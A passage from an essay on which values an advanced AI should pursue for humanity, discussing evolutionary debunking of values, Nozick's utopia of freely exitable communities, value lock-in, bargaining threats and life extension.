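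A debunker would therefore tell the woman to give up her wish to avenge her brother. But evolution explains her love for her brother at least as well as it explains her wish for revenge. Anyone who wants to keep the love and drop the wish for revenge needs another reason, such as that revenge does more harm. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, partly because they may discredit far too many beliefs. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views share influence over what an AI does.

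Dearnaley can reply that he only describes what people want and sets aside whether evolved values are correct. But people would have to still endorse the future after reflecting on their values, and some who learn where their desire for revenge came from will want to be rid of it.

### Many communities with open doors

The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one society could be best for everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses, Hugh Hefner and many others, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them.

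Nozick imagines that you can create any world you like and fill it with any people you like, but that those people can do the same. If you make yourself king of a million adoring subjects, they can leave for worlds of their own where nobody rules them. A world will last only if its inhabitants can't think of a better one that others would also be willing to stay in. The nearest real equivalent is a wide range of communities that people can join and leave. Some might share all their property, and others might ban alcohol or live like monks. Nozick's utopia is the framework that lets these communities exist side by side and protects the right to leave them.

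People with very different ideals could live in this framework, since one group could have a world full of relatives and another a world full of novelty. People from mobile bands would also understand it right away, because a Hadza man who dislikes his camp leaves. But he can do that because he loses almost nothing. A woman whose community is the only one that speaks her language would lose a great deal by leaving, even if the designers paid for the journey and gave her a house.

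Children are a harder case, as Nozick admitted. Someone has to make sure they know what other communities are like, yet their parents may think it vital that they never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the court had not heard what most of the children wanted. The Amish do let young people decide for themselves whether to join the church, and by most estimates more than 80% join. Their way of life may suit them, but leaving is also hard for someone with eight years of schooling whose friends and family are all staying.

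Adults will always choose much of what children value, and no community can avoid this by letting children form their own values from the start. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that extrapolated what each infant's mind would want and gave it that. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so the AI might turn it into some kind of super-infant, to its parents' grief. The framework can at least require adults to teach children to read and talk to outsiders, so that the children can survive somewhere else.

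Free exit is harder to defend when a practice has victims. Newborn twins can't move to another valley to escape a band that kills them, and if hunting is wrong, antelope can't use free exit to escape it either. The framework therefore needs some rules that apply everywhere, and those rules will reflect somebody's values. Nozick's rules forbid force and theft, but he thought a free system would let a man sell himself into slavery, which many other defenders of freedom would not allow.

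Yudkowsky describes a worse case, in which most people remain selfish even after reflection. They might approve a rule that lets anyone do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. Voters would lose nothing under this rule, and the victims couldn't vote against it. Letting people leave freely reduces the number of things they have to agree on, but they still have to agree on who counts as a victim and when outsiders may step in. Wealth would make some of this easier, since a mother with enough milk and medicine has less reason to kill a twin, but it wouldn't settle other disagreements, such as whether people may hunt.

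### Keeping choices reversible

People who expect to be wrong about something should avoid decisions that nobody can undo. This is why Yudkowsky didn't want to begin by granting each individual's wishes. Humanity could start by deciding together and later let individuals go their own way, but he thought individuals who started out separate would have no way to redesign the whole arrangement. A libertarian reader worried that a majority could then coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky admitted it could, but said if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

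Reversibility is little help to people who have edited away their wish to reverse a change. Preventing lock-in also requires an authority that can stop any group from imposing its values on everyone, for as long as the utopia lasts. An authority that strong could lock in its own values. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could make such lock-in possible within our lifetimes, because rulers could rely on AI systems that never die or change their minds.

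### If other people's values are dangerous too

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why slightly wrong values should be dangerous only in machines. He argues that people who fear such machines should also fear giving as much power to other humans, even humans who have reflected on their values. By the same argument, the woman from 20,000 years ago would have as much reason to fear the designers of a utopia as they have to fear a machine.

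Whether humans are similar enough to be safe depends on how much similarity an optimized future requires. Carlsmith puts more hope in the way people already deal with disagreement. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he points out that we normally protect ourselves from our neighbours through tolerance, compromise and respect for boundaries, rather than by making them want what we want. Under these norms, someone with very different values, such as a man who cares only about clocks, can be a good neighbour if he keeps his clocks in his own house.

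Hanson thinks people who fear alien values in machines, but not in human descendants, are favoring their own kind. Carlsmith agrees that being different is not wrong in itself, but he argues that we can object to successors who would kill us or seize power, whatever they are made of. If he is right, how our descendants gain power may matter more than how far their values have moved.

The research group Forethought examined the question of convergence in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could avoid every obvious disaster and still miss most of the value it might have had. One reason is that the value of a future may behave more like a product than a sum. If it depends on five things, such as how people treat animals and digital minds, and people get each of them 80% right, the future achieves only about a third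 (0.8⁵) of the best possible value.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to agree on the best future and also want to bring it about. People with different ideals often agree today because health, peace and wealth help with almost any goal. That agreement could disappear once everyone has all three. They are more hopeful about bargains. If one group cares about the Earth's forests and another about distant galaxies, each can have nearly everything it wants.

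Their pessimism applies mainly to ideals that can always use more resources. A woman who wants living children, her sister nearby and a full stomach would find a great many futures close to perfect. She need not agree with the philosophers who would say that she was missing most of what the galaxies could offer.

Bargaining has its own danger, since some people may threaten to make things terrible. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how bad this could be. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a lottery will choose one person to rule everything. Ninety-nine people in a hundred would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, while the hundredth would create a hell worth −100. The lottery's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the other 99 would do better to give the hundredth person everything in return for a promise not to create hell.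 A framework for people who disagree therefore has to ensure, before bargaining starts, that nobody can gain by threatening the rest.

### Three centuries of life under each strategy

Suppose the designers can keep people young for 300 years. An AI that followed the first strategy would consider both how many people today want to live that long and what they would want after meeting 200-year-olds who did or didn't still enjoy life. Yudkowsky says ageing and dying are the opposite of what he would prefer as a law of nature. Other people might reflect just as long and still want to make room for their grandchildren.

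Since the AI should be quicker to prevent things than to impose them, it would probably offer the treatment without forcing it on anyone. But if even making the offer required nearly everyone's agreement, a small group who thought death was good for people could keep the treatment from everyone else.

Designers who followed the second strategy would find that people had evolved a strong fear of dying soon, but no particular opinion about living to 250, since nobody had ever had the choice. They would cure the diseases that kill children and young parents, and let individuals decide whether to live for centuries. A debunker would add that the fear of death is poor evidence that a longer life is better, because natural selection would have produced that fear either way.

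In a future with many communities, the woman's band could refuse the treatment and let its elders die at 80, while people in the next valley lived for 300 years. Refusing the treatment is harder to reverse than accepting it, because someone who takes it can stop, but someone who dies without it can't change her mind. This is a good reason to keep the treatment available in every valley, including to young people whose parents have taught them that it is shameful. Their elders might, with some justification, see that as an attack on their way of life.

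The band would also be affected by its neighbours' choices. In the next valley, the same people could stay in charge for centuries, keeping opinions that would otherwise have died with them. The woman's great-grandchildren might have to bargain over the hunting grounds with the same people she did.
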